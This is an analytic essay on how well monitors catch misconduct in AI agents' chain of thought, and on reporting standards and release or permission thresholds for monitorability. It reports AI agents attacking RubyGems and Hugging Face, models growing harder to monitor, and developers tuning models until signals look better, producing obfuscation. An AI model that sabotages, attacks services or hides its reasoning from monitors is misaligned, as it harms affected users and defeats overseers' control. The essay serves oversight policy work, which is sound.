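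The argument also depends on how often the agent tries to do harm. Suppose agents complete 100 million tasks and attempt sabotage in one task in a million, or 100 times. If the monitor misses 3 percent of these attempts, three go undetected. If a new model makes only 50 attempts but the monitor misses 12 percent of them, six go undetected, twice as many as before.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. Fewer alarms could mean that models attempt misbehavior less often or that the monitor catches a smaller share of it, so it is difficult to tell which effect is larger.

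METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and of what kind. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Partly because of the model's test results, it added monitoring for misalignment to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. This extends monitoring to more tasks, but doesn't by itself make the monitor better at recognising misconduct in any one of them.

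### Reports to regulators and proposed standards

Developers report monitorability to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice that Constantin describes. These reports help the office compare companies only if the companies measure the same thing. A recall of 90 percent with a strong monitor and long CoTs isn't comparable to the same recall with a weak monitor and short CoTs.

*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends more research on CoT monitorability and developing standards for it. The brief warns that other considerations may override its recommendations, such as the possible safety benefits of supervising a model's reasoning during training.

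A useful standard would probably require two scores, one from a fixed reference monitor to show how the models themselves are changing, and one from the developer's best monitor to show how much protection overseers have now. It should also require developers to report the number of test cases, the upper bound on the miss rate and the agent's refusal rate. An outside body such as UK AISI could hold some of the cases privately so that developers can't train on them.

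### Should a model have to pass before release?

A release threshold would go further than a reporting standard by keeping models off the market until they passed. One argument for it is accountability. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers must not make models more capable at the expense of making them easy to scrutinize. It cites a series of attacks by AI agents in 2026, including one in May on the software service RubyGems that independent researchers only recently traced to OpenAI's agents. If investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did and why, it is harder to hold anyone responsible or prevent a repeat.

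The other main argument is about competition. Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. A company that accepts a slower or more expensive model to keep its reasoning visible may lose customers to one that doesn't. A threshold that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage.

To pass a monitorability test, a developer might have to make a substantial sacrifice, such as accepting the "monitorability tax" of a smaller model or giving up a more efficient architecture. If the rejected model would have behaved better, users could end up with one that is easier to monitor but does more harm.

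A threshold would be hard to enforce with small tests. If the rule is to catch at least 95 of 100 cases, a system with a true recall of 93 percent has a 29 percent chance of passing. If the developer can try three times with new cases, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 64 percent. Requiring a bound on the miss rate instead of a raw score, and counting every attempt, would fix this, but the tests would need many more cases. A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep adjusting a model until its signal looks better, which can produce obfuscation instead of better conduct.

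A rule specific to the CoT could also become outdated. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond CoT monitoring. The rule could instead require overseers to detect specified misconduct from whatever evidence they have. A developer could then meet it with probes, if the probes worked well enough.

The case for a threshold on permissions seems stronger than the case for a single threshold on release. A model that often evades monitors might still be acceptable for answering questions, but not for running critical infrastructure without supervision. Developers could also apply permission limits internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were internal OpenAI agents, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.
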